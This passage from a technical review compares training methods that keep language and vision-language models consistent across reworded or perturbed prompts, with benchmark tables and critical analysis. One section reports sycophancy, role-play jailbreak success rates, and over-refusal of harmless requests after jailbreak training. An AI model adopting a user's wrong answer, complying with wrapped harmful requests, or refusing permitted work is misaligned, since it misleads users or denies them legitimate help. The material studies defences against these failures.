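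PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, gives the clearest evidence for PIRL. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, template stress lowered accuracy by 6.7 points under GRPO, 2.6 for the five-template model and 0.8 with PIRL. PIRL's accuracy under stress was 5.3 points higher than the five-template model's. The benchmark is large enough for these differences to be meaningful, since 6.7 points is about 450 questions, whereas PIRL's 1.1-point gain on OlympiadBench-Physics is about five questions.

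On MathVista, PIRL's scores were less favourable than its change under stress. Accuracy changed by −4.4 points for GRPO, −0.7 for the five-template model and +0.3 for PIRL. But PIRL's clean score of 68.6% was 1.5 points below GRPO's and barely above the untrained model's. Under stress, PIRL scored 68.9%, compared with 69.3% for the five-template model and 69.6% for the untrained model. PIRL had gained little accuracy from training, so it had little to lose when the template changed.

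GMAI-MMBench, another medical benchmark, is the main exception. PIRL's score there fell by 2.7 points under stress on both models, more than the score of either version of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PIRL still had a higher stressed score than the other trained models because its unstressed score was higher. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its stressed score was the lowest of the four, 2.6 points below the untrained model's.

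The five-template baseline's changes on the medical benchmarks are −1.3, −2.6 and −1.3 points on both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and PIRL's are +0.8, −0.8 and −2.7 points on both. Six matches to a tenth of a point between different base models are hard to attribute to chance, and the paper does not discuss them. The error margins are also odd. On any one benchmark, the margin for the change is identical for every method and both models, including the untrained models, which have no training seeds. Until someone reruns the medical tests, the Qwen3-VL-8B results are not a dependable replication of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B results.

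Tang and colleagues also varied the number of templates in the exam test. On in-distribution questions, GRPO fell by 1.8 points, while the five-template model stayed at 49.5% and PIRL stayed at 51.1%. On out-of-distribution questions, PIRL rose from 40.5% to 41.2% as the number of templates increased to ten. These averages do not match the exam scores in the tables, where the only out-of-distribution exam benchmark never exceeds 27.4%, so they are useful only for showing how scores change with the number of templates.

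### Accuracy after stronger changes

Besides template changes, the mutation test includes the image changes, distracting sentences and altered answer options that Tang and colleagues reserved for testing. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 | +0.4 | −3.6 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| MathVista | −47.0 | −48.5 | −48.7 | −47.2 |
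| OlympiadBench-Physics | −4.1 | −3.1 | −3.5 | −4.1 |
| VQA-RAD | +1.4 | −12.1 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
| PathVQA | −2.6 | −5.8 | −3.7 | −3.1 |
| GMAI-MMBench | −7.5 | −7.6 | −7.7 | −7.2 |
| DocVQA | −20.7 | −22.8 | −21.2 | −20.5 |
| Average | −11.4 | −14.8 | −13.5 | −12.9 |

On MathVista every method fell to between 21% and 22%, because the test turned multiple-choice questions into harder, open-ended ones. Changes to page layout lowered every method's DocVQA score by about 20 points, and Tang and colleagues concede that such changes alter the task. A drop on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether a model gives the same answer to equivalent prompts.

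Without those two benchmarks, the average change is −6.4 points for GRPO, −4.9 for the five-template baseline and −4.6 for PIRL. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the changes are −6.6, −4.8 and −4.2. PIRL lost less than the template baseline on both models. The untrained models lost the least, 2.5 and 2.7 points.

On VQA-RAD, which uses radiology images, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's clean score from 64.7% to 73.5%. On mutated questions, however, both GRPO (61.4%) and PIRL (65.3%) scored below the untrained model (66.1%). On Qwen3-VL-8B, PIRL scored higher than the untrained model on mutated questions, 71.2% to 69.0%.

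On OlympiadBench-Physics, PIRL lost a point more than GRPO but still finished ahead, by 5.5% to 4.4%, because it started higher.

### What the ablation isolates

Tang and colleagues ran an ablation on the three exam benchmarks, removing parts of their method to find out which ones matter. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The row for five templates alone is calculated from the main results because the published ablation omits it.

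| Training | Clean | New templates | Change | Mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 | 41.9 | −2.3 | 25.8 |
| Five templates | 44.2 | 43.6 | −0.6 | 26.6 |
| New reward and adversary | 44.3 | 43.4 | −0.9 | 26.0 |
| Five templates and new reward | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Full PIRL | 44.5 | 45.1 | +0.6 | 27.0 |

Moving from GRPO to full PIRL improves the change under template stress by 2.9 points. Five templates account for 1.7 points, the new reward for 0.6, and the adversary and penalty together for the remaining 0.6. Tang and colleagues accept that the difference between the full method and templates plus the new reward is within noise. They present the reward and the adversary as principled additions with "no detectable cost", and do not claim that either is necessary.

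The ablation has no row that removes only the penalty. Without the adversary, the perturbed prompt is the clean prompt and the divergence is zero, so removing the adversary also disables the penalty. Separating their effects would require a run that keeps the adversary and sets λ to 0. The 0.6-point difference could come entirely from training on perturbed instructions, entirely from the penalty, or from chance. The ablation also does not isolate the new way of computing advantages.

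If the published margin of 0.5 points is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a 0.6-point difference is only 1.5 standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 13 seeds per configuration.

The choice of benchmark also limits the ablation. On exam questions, templates alone remove most of GRPO's loss, which leaves little for the penalty to improve. PIRL's lead over the template baseline is largest on PathVQA, so an ablation there would have a much larger difference to explain.

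### Agreement, attacks and other models

Tang and colleagues report accuracy, but the penalty acts on agreement between clean and perturbed outputs. On PathVQA with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PIRL scored 49.3% in the clean test and 48.5% in the stressed one. From these scores alone, the share of questions that changed between right and wrong could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every question it got right in the stressed test was also right in the clean one, to 97.8%, if no question was right both times. The true figure is surely much nearer the lower end. Tang and colleagues do not report how often the extracted answer changed, which would have measured agreement directly.

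The paper also doesn't report divergence before and after training, so it is unknown whether the penalty reduced token-level divergence on new templates, or whether models with lower divergence changed their answers less often. A developer could test this by training at several values of λ and recording divergence and the rate of answer changes on the same held-out paraphrases. If divergence fell but the answers changed just as often, the penalty would mostly be making the phrasing uniform.

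The results do not separate formatting errors from wrong answers. The evaluation checks exact and numerical answers with a program and uses GPT-4.1-nano to grade open-ended ones. A lenient grader may accept a correct answer in the wrong format, which would have earned −1 in training. Some of the accuracy lost under new templates could come from bad formatting and some from bad reasoning, and the three-level reward directly addresses only the formatting.

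Both tests use changes fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attack would search for wording that makes the particular model under test fail. Results from robots suggest that this difference matters, since SA-PPO's Hopper policy kept far more reward under an attack that maximised the divergence it had trained on than under a different attack. PIRL's average accuracy over templates also doesn't show its accuracy on the worst template.

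The PIRL models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B lost less accuracy under GRPO than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, so a penalty may help stronger models less, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Every task includes an image, so the experiments give no figures for text-only reasoning. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations* trains for consistency on text, as does *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), where a model answers from retrieved documents. The latter rewards agreement across paraphrases, and its optional KL term is the ordinary penalty for diverging from a reference model.

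### Penalising sensitivity in robot models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. They combine the large pretrained networks of language models with the control problems in which SA-PPO was tested. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tuned such a model with a PPO loss and two extra terms:

minimise  PPO loss + α · sensitivity to the observation + β · change in the average action

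The sensitivity term is the squared length of the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the observation. A cap on this term prevents extreme penalties. The other term compares the average action before and after an update, so it resembles the penalty on drift from the previous policy.

No perturbed input appears in the sensitivity term, but it is closely related to the robustness penalty. For a tiny shift r, the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs is about ½ rᵀHr, the approximation behind virtual adversarial training. The sum of H's diagonal entries equals the average squared gradient that Zhang and colleagues penalise, provided the actions come from the current policy. For a random shift of length ε in d dimensions, this gives

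average KL ≈ ε² · (average squared gradient) / (2d)

In the earlier two-pixel example, this average is 2.5ε², compared with 4.5ε² in the worst direction. The sensitivity term therefore acts like a KL penalty for tiny random noise, and protects less against a deliberate search for the worst direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested RobustVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT learned only by imitating demonstrations, and RIPT-VLA used reinforcement learning with a reward for success but no robustness terms. The curriculum version of RobustVLA raises the training noise as the robot succeeds more often and lowers it as the robot fails more often.

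| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five image disturbances | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Average of three levels of action noise | 53.5 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Rotated image and mild action noise | 69.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 82.1 |

On disturbed images, the gain over RIPT-VLA was 1.7 points. It was largest for rotation, where success rose from 79.0% to 82.6%. It was at most 1.3 points for colour changes, blocked regions and erased patches, where RIPT-VLA already succeeded at least 95% of the time. On the combined test, the version without the curriculum beat RIPT-VLA by only 0.5 points, and adding the curriculum raised success by another 3.4 points. On that test's Object tasks, the version without the curriculum succeeded less often than RIPT-VLA (68.2% against 72.2%).

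Zhang and colleagues report that removing either penalty lowered success on one group of tasks under the combined disturbance, and that the penalties' exact weights mattered little. This supports the individual penalties better than PIRL's ablation supports its penalty. But the main results include no measure of variation between runs, so differences of one or two points are hard to judge. Large rotations are also well outside the range where a local gradient describes the divergence accurately.

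A different method with the same name, *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has larger effects but uses no reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes π0, a published robot model, on recorded demonstrations. An input term trains the model to reproduce the demonstrated action when the image or instruction changes, and an output term trains it against the worst small errors in the action itself. A selection rule determines which kind of input perturbation to train on, favouring the kinds that raise the loss most while still trying those it has rarely selected.

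| Training | Success without perturbation | Average under 17 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| π0, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Randomly chosen input perturbations | 94.8 | 61.8 |
| Full method | 95.5 | 76.6 |
| Without the input term | 96.0 | 64.8 |
| Without the output term | 94.9 | 71.7 |
| Without the selection rule | 94.9 | 69.3 |

The input term matters most, since removing it lowers performance by 11.8 points. It also raised success from 78.7% to 91.3% on instructions with changed words and from 84.7% to 93.9% on those with changed sentence structure. Random perturbations did not improve the overall average, which fits Raileanu and colleagues' finding that the choice of edit can matter more than the penalty. However, the evaluation includes kinds of perturbation used in training. Under external forces, which were not used in training, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

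Guo and colleagues' input term pulls the perturbed output towards a demonstrator's action, whereas PIRL's penalty pulls it towards the model's own clean output. The demonstrator's action is a correct target even where the model's clean behaviour is poor. The 14-point gain is evidence that training for consistent behaviour across inputs helps, but it cannot be used to estimate what a KL penalty would add to reward training.

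## Training methods that seek the same stability without the penalty

Developers can train a model to answer equivalent prompts consistently without penalising divergence, by changing the training data or the reward, using a supervised loss, or adding noise inside the model. These methods differ most in how they choose the target answer for a perturbed prompt. Some use an answer key, while others use the model's own answer to the clean prompt or a vote among its answers.

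### Perturbed training data

The simplest method perturbs the prompts and leaves the training algorithm unchanged, as the five-template baseline and Zhao and colleagues' augmented runs did. In *Vision Matters*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied it to mathematics problems with diagrams. For each image, they chose one of three edits at random: placing an unrelated picture beside it, blending in an unrelated picture at 5% to 20% strength, or rotating it by up to about 15 degrees. GRPO then sampled responses to the edited image only and scored them against the answer key, so the clean image never entered the loss.

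For all five training datasets, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the edits gave higher average accuracy on four standard benchmarks than training without them. The gains were 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points (the paper reports these as relative gains of 1.0% to 2.1%). The benchmarks use ordinary images, so they measure clean accuracy but not the robustness gap.

Heavy blurring, which removes information that the question needs, lowered average accuracy from 53.3% to 52.3% with GRPO on the geometry dataset GeoQA. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a recorded correct response to a recorded wrong one, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 40.4%. A likely reason is that DPO teaches the model to guess by favouring the correct response even when nobody could derive it from the blurred diagram, whereas GRPO scores only what the model itself writes from that diagram.

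*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-use agents, which are language models that call software functions such as a search or a payment service. It applies 22 kinds of perturbation to 199 tasks. Across 21 models, typing errors and paraphrases reduced accuracy by less than 5%, whereas misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed reduced it by roughly 40%, and runtime errors, such as a timeout on the first call, by roughly 30%.

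Zhou and colleagues then ran GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing 4,000 clean training examples with perturbed ones. The perturbations covered wording, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but not runtime errors. Compared with a public model that had the same training on clean examples, the new model closed about 27% of the gap for each of misleading descriptions and runtime errors. At that rate, a loss of 30 points would shrink to about 22. Clean accuracy was 64.3%, against 63.8% for the public model, a difference well within the margin of 6.5 points. They suggest that the training made the model retry failed calls more persistently.

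A divergence penalty would be hard to apply to runtime errors. The agent should use the result of a successful call but try again after a timeout, so its clean output is the wrong target in the second case. Training on perturbed data avoids this problem because the reward defines success separately for each situation.

However, training on perturbed data does not by itself reward agreement between clean and perturbed outputs. Suppose a model answers correctly every time on the original image and half the time on a rotated copy. If GRPO normalises the two groups of responses separately, every response to the original image has an advantage of zero, and the update never compares responses across the two images.

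### A shared reward for two views

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, built that comparison into the reward. Their method, ConsistRoll, draws half of each GRPO group from the original image and half from a rotated copy, then pairs the responses off. Each response earns

reward = [its answer is correct] + λ · [both answers in the pair are correct and agree]

where a bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Here λ is the weight of a bonus, and its default is 0.5. The method normalises all the rewards together. In this example, the model gets one pair entirely right and the other half right.

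| Response | Correct | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, original | Yes | 1 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Pair 1, rotated | Yes | 1 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Pair 2, original | Yes | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair 2, rotated | No | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.63 |

With the bonus, the correct response in pair 2 gets no push, because its partner was wrong. When a question has only one correct answer, two correct answers always agree, so the bonus in effect pays for joint correctness. Zou and colleagues show that the average reward is then

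½ · (p₀ + p₁) + λ · p₀ · p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a correct answer on the original and the rotated image.

This objective always pushes both probabilities upwards. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time on the original and 60% on the rotated copy. With λ at 0.5, the pressure to raise the 20% is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8, and the pressure to raise the 60% is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. A KL penalty does not depend on which answer is correct, so if it were anchored to the original, it would pull the 60% down towards the 20%.

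Unlike ConsistRoll, however, a KL penalty can still act when all the sampled responses earn the same reward.

The table gives average scores in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained mainly on geometry. The last column is the mean of the other three, and the figure for the untrained model is calculated from its published averages.

| Training | Mathematics | General image questions | Hallucination test | Overall |
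|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 50.6 | 67.8 | 46.3 | 54.9 |
| Rotated images, λ = 0 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 46.9 | 55.4 |
| ConsistRoll, λ = 0.1 | 51.5 | 69.9 | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| ConsistRoll, λ = 0.5 | 52.8 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| ConsistRoll, λ = 1 | 51.3 | 69.7 | 46.9 | 56.0 |

Adding the bonus to training with rotated images raises the score by 2.1 points. Much of this gain recovers losses from GRPO, which lowered the score on general image questions by 4 points. ConsistRoll scores 1.8 points higher overall than the untrained model. The comparison doesn't include variation between runs, and the score at λ = 0.5 is more than a point above those at 0.3 and 0.7, so part of its lead may be chance. According to the published algorithm, the run with λ = 0 still normalises both images together, so it doesn't test ordinary augmentation with separate groups.

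Zou and colleagues also counted how often rotating the image changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a measure missing from the PIRL results. On 754 geometry questions, this happened 135 times for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training, 120 times after GRPO and 94 times after ConsistRoll. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the counts were 104, 91 and 57. ConsistRoll trains on rotated images, so the test does not cover new perturbations. The comparison also lacks a run trained on rotated images without the bonus, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

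ConsistRoll generates no more responses than GRPO, but each image gets only half of them. The choice of perturbation also matters here. When Zou and colleagues replaced rotation with random noise, most of the gain disappeared, and the overall score was about 55.9%.

### Rewarding equal entropy

Some tasks, such as career advice, have no answer key. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* therefore computes its reward from the text alone. The method takes two prompts that differ only in the user's stated gender and measures the Shannon entropy of each response, which depends on how evenly the text is spread over different symbols. The reward is a weighted sum of two scores. One rises with the response's entropy, a stand-in for how informative it is, and the other rises as the entropies of the two responses get closer.

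Two answers can have the same entropy but different content. "Choose nursing, not engineering" and "Choose engineering, not nursing" give opposite advice, but their entropies are identical because they contain the same letters the same number of times. A model could give every man one answer and every woman the other and still receive the full stability score. In the pens question, 84 and 48 would also count as equally informative. A KL penalty would detect both differences because it compares the probabilities of particular tokens in a particular order.

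The experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 250 steps. On job questions, mean entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither original gap was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16). When 51 questions were tested individually, three gaps were significant before training and two afterwards, which is about as many as chance would produce. The results therefore don't establish that the model had a consistent gap for training to remove. The paper also acknowledges that entropy may miss what users mean by consistency.

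### Copying the clean response or the clean activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a supervised loss instead of a reward to address two failures in which added text changes the model's behaviour. In sycophancy, the model adopts a wrong answer because the user favours it. In a jailbreak, a role-play or similar wrapping leads the model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

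They compared two methods, both of which use the model's clean behaviour as the target:

- Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, matches outputs. The model writes a response to the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to write the same response after the wrapped prompt.
- Activation Consistency Training (ACT) matches internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, at every layer, over the final tokens that both prompts share. It does not train on a response at all.

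BCT is closely related to the robustness penalty. If the model samples the clean response from its full distribution, BCT's average loss equals KL(clean ‖ perturbed) plus a constant. Unlike PIRL's anchor, which shifts as the model is updated, BCT's target comes from the starting model and stays fixed throughout training.

A fixed target can become outdated. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on sycophancy examples with responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used BCT's fresh responses instead, its accuracy was 89.1%. A milder version of this problem could occur in a long reinforcement-learning run with a frozen clean target, as the model improves.

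The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Gemma 3 27B resisted a wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and reached 89.2% with BCT, but only 86.7% with ACT.

The methods differed much more on jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded (lower is better) and the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered (higher is better). The harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

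| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest harmless requests | WildJailbreak harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
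| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

BCT blocked nearly all attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 2% before training. Every target response in the jailbreak data was a refusal, so refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak also reduced the loss. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the data would correct the excess refusals.

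ACT blocked far fewer attacks but caused fewer refusals of harmless requests. The paper concludes that it had "virtually no impact on benign refusals", which fits three of the four comparisons in the table. But Gemini's answer rate on XSTest fell by 8 percentage points. That test has only 86 requests and the margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

On Gemma 3 4B, training with BCT to match outputs increased the distance between the model's internal activations for the clean and perturbed prompts, while training with ACT barely changed the BCT loss. Applying both methods to Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone. Low output divergence is therefore no evidence that a model processes two prompts in the same way.

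Both methods rely on the clean behaviour being good, so they can copy its errors. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one. This filter supplies some of the information that an answer key would. Without it, they point out, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

### Voting across templates

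A majority vote over several wordings of a prompt can replace the output from a single clean prompt, which is an unreliable reference. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) does this for classification tasks with 4 to 15 templates each. If more than half of the templates lead to the same label, the method trains the model to give that label under every template. Otherwise, it skips the question. It also adds divergence terms that pull less confident predictions towards the most confident predictions in the majority.

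Suppose five wordings of the pens question produce 84, 84, 84, 74 and 74. The method trains all five towards the majority answer, 84, even if the original wording gave 74. But if three of the five had produced 74, it would train them all towards 74.

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. With two possible answers and independent votes, five wordings that each produce the right answer 70% of the time give a correct majority 84% of the time. At 40% each, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. Votes from the same model are not independent, so the benefit for a good model is usually smaller.

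Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows average changes from the untrained model, in percentage points. Agreement is the probability that two random templates produce the same label, and F1 is an accuracy measure that balances false and missed labels. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, trains the output under one template to match the output under another, without using labels.

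| Training | Agreement | Average F1 | Spread of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority label only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Full method | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The majority label produced essentially all of the gain in agreement, and the divergence terms added about 0.6 points of F1. Swarm distillation, which only matches distributions, did not improve agreement. These results are evidence against using a divergence penalty without a reliable target, but weaker evidence against PIRL, where the task reward supplies a target and the clean side stays fixed during each update.

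The gains carried over to templates the model had not seen in training and to other datasets, where agreement rose by 7.5 points on average. But on WiC, a test of word meanings, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5% to 10.0%. The untrained model was already poor at this task, and the vote made its errors more uniform. Hejabi and colleagues tested only models with 3 billion parameters. They also tested only tasks with a fixed list of labels, so open-ended reasoning would need a different way to count votes.

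### Noise inside the model

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the policy instead of the prompt. Developers often compress a trained model by deleting parts of it (pruning) or storing its weights less precisely (quantisation), which can badly degrade agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one agent, deleting 20% of the feed-forward channels (intermediate values computed in every layer) cut the success rate on a simulated shopping task from 57.0% to 2.3%.

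Their method, SPrPO, multiplies each of these channels by 1 plus a small random number while the agent acts and learns. The random number's standard deviation is

noise level = base level · estimated improvement / (channel sensitivity)^(α/2)

A channel's sensitivity is the squared rate at which a change in the channel alters the training objective. When α is 1, a channel that is four times as sensitive gets half as much noise. The estimated improvement is the squared length of the policy gradient. Measuring both takes one extra forward and backward pass per update but no extra responses.

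The table gives success rates in per cent on the shopping task for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Intact | Random noise | 5% of channels dropped | 20% of channels pruned | 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 57.0 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 45.2 |
| Equal noise on every channel | 50.6 | 17.9 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 52.3 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 34.9 |
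| SPrPO | 60.0 | 30.1 | 20.9 | 12.4 | 55.7 |

SPrPO did best in every column, although it still lost most of its success under heavy pruning. Training with adversarial noise produced a worse agent than training without noise, even after Wang and colleagues reduced the noise's strength to keep training stable. This is the opposite of the TRADES result for images, where searched perturbations protected the classifier and random ones did not.

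None of these tests changes a prompt. Rewording a prompt also alters the channels, but the words determine the pattern of the changes, so a model that tolerates random noise may not tolerate rewording. SPrPO addresses a related problem, and a developer could combine it with any of the methods that work on prompts.

### Which methods have met in the same experiment

Most of these papers compare a method with the most similar alternatives. Zou and colleagues compared results on the same rotated images with and without their bonus. Irpan and colleagues ran BCT, ACT and DPO on the same pairs of prompts. DPO blocked about as many jailbreaks on Gemini as BCT but caused more refusals on WildJailbreak. Hejabi and colleagues compared their full method with the vote alone and with swarm distillation. Tang and colleagues compared PIRL with GRPO on one template and on five.

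None of these experiments compares a KL robustness penalty in reinforcement learning with one of the alternatives. Scores from separate papers cannot replace such a comparison. On MathVista, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.2% after ConsistRoll and 68.6% after PIRL, but the training data and the evaluation differed.

ConsistRoll and PIRL would be the most informative pair to compare, since both modify GRPO and need equivalent versions of a question. A fair test would use the same starting model, perturbed prompts and number of responses for each, and include a run that uses the perturbed prompts without either method. It would count how many answers change under perturbations not used in training.

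In the table, a dense signal gives feedback at many tokens or activations, while a sparse one gives a single score per response.

| Method | Needs an answer key | Can copy the model's errors | Signal | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness penalty (PIRL) | Only for the task reward | Yes, from the clean prompt | Dense | One forward pass per update, plus the search; about 25% more time in total |
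| GRPO on perturbed data | Yes | No, if the answer stays valid | Sparse | Only the cost of making the perturbed inputs |
| ConsistRoll | Yes | No, if the answer stays valid | Sparse | Almost none; the two images share the responses |
| Equal-entropy reward | No | Yes; it never checks content | Sparse | Responses to both prompts in each pair |
| BCT | No, but the clean responses may need filtering | Yes, from the clean prompt | Dense | One generated response per clean prompt, then fine-tuning |
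| ACT | No, but the clean prompts may need filtering | Yes, from the clean prompt | Dense | One forward pass per clean prompt; no generated responses |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | No | Yes, when the majority is wrong | Dense, on answer tokens | Training passes over 4 to 15 versions of each question |
| SPrPO | Only for the task reward | No | Sparse | One forward and one backward pass per update |
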